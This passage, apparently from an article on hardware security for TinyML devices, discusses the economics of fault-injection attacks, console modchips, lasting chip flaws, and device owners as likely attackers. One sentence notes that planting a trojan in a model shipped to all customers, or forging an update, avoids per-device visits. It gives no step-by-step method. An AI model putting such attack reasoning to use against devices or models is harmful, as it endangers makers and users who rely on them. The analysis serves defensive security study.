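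The argument that these attacks are practical rests on the number of identical devices. If an expert spends $30,000 on equipment to find a weakness in a lock that has sold 100,000 units, the equipment costs 30 cents per lock. Later attackers may not need to be experts. The games console on Liu and colleagues' list was attacked with a ready-made modification chip, so the person installing it doesn't have to work out the attack. Hardware weaknesses also last. According to heise online, Raspberry Pi will fix some of the flaws from its contest only in later versions of the chip.

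An attacker who uses fault injection must visit every device, even if someone else has already worked out the method. No visits are needed if the attacker plants a trojan in a model that the maker ships to all its customers, or forges an update that every unit accepts.

The hacks on Liu and colleagues' list also suggest that a device's owner is the person most likely to use fault injection. Someone modifying a console or a car usually owns it, and so has much more time than a stranger to open the case and repeat failed attempts. For TinyML, the attacker might be a customer who gains when a meter or a monitoring camera makes mistakes.
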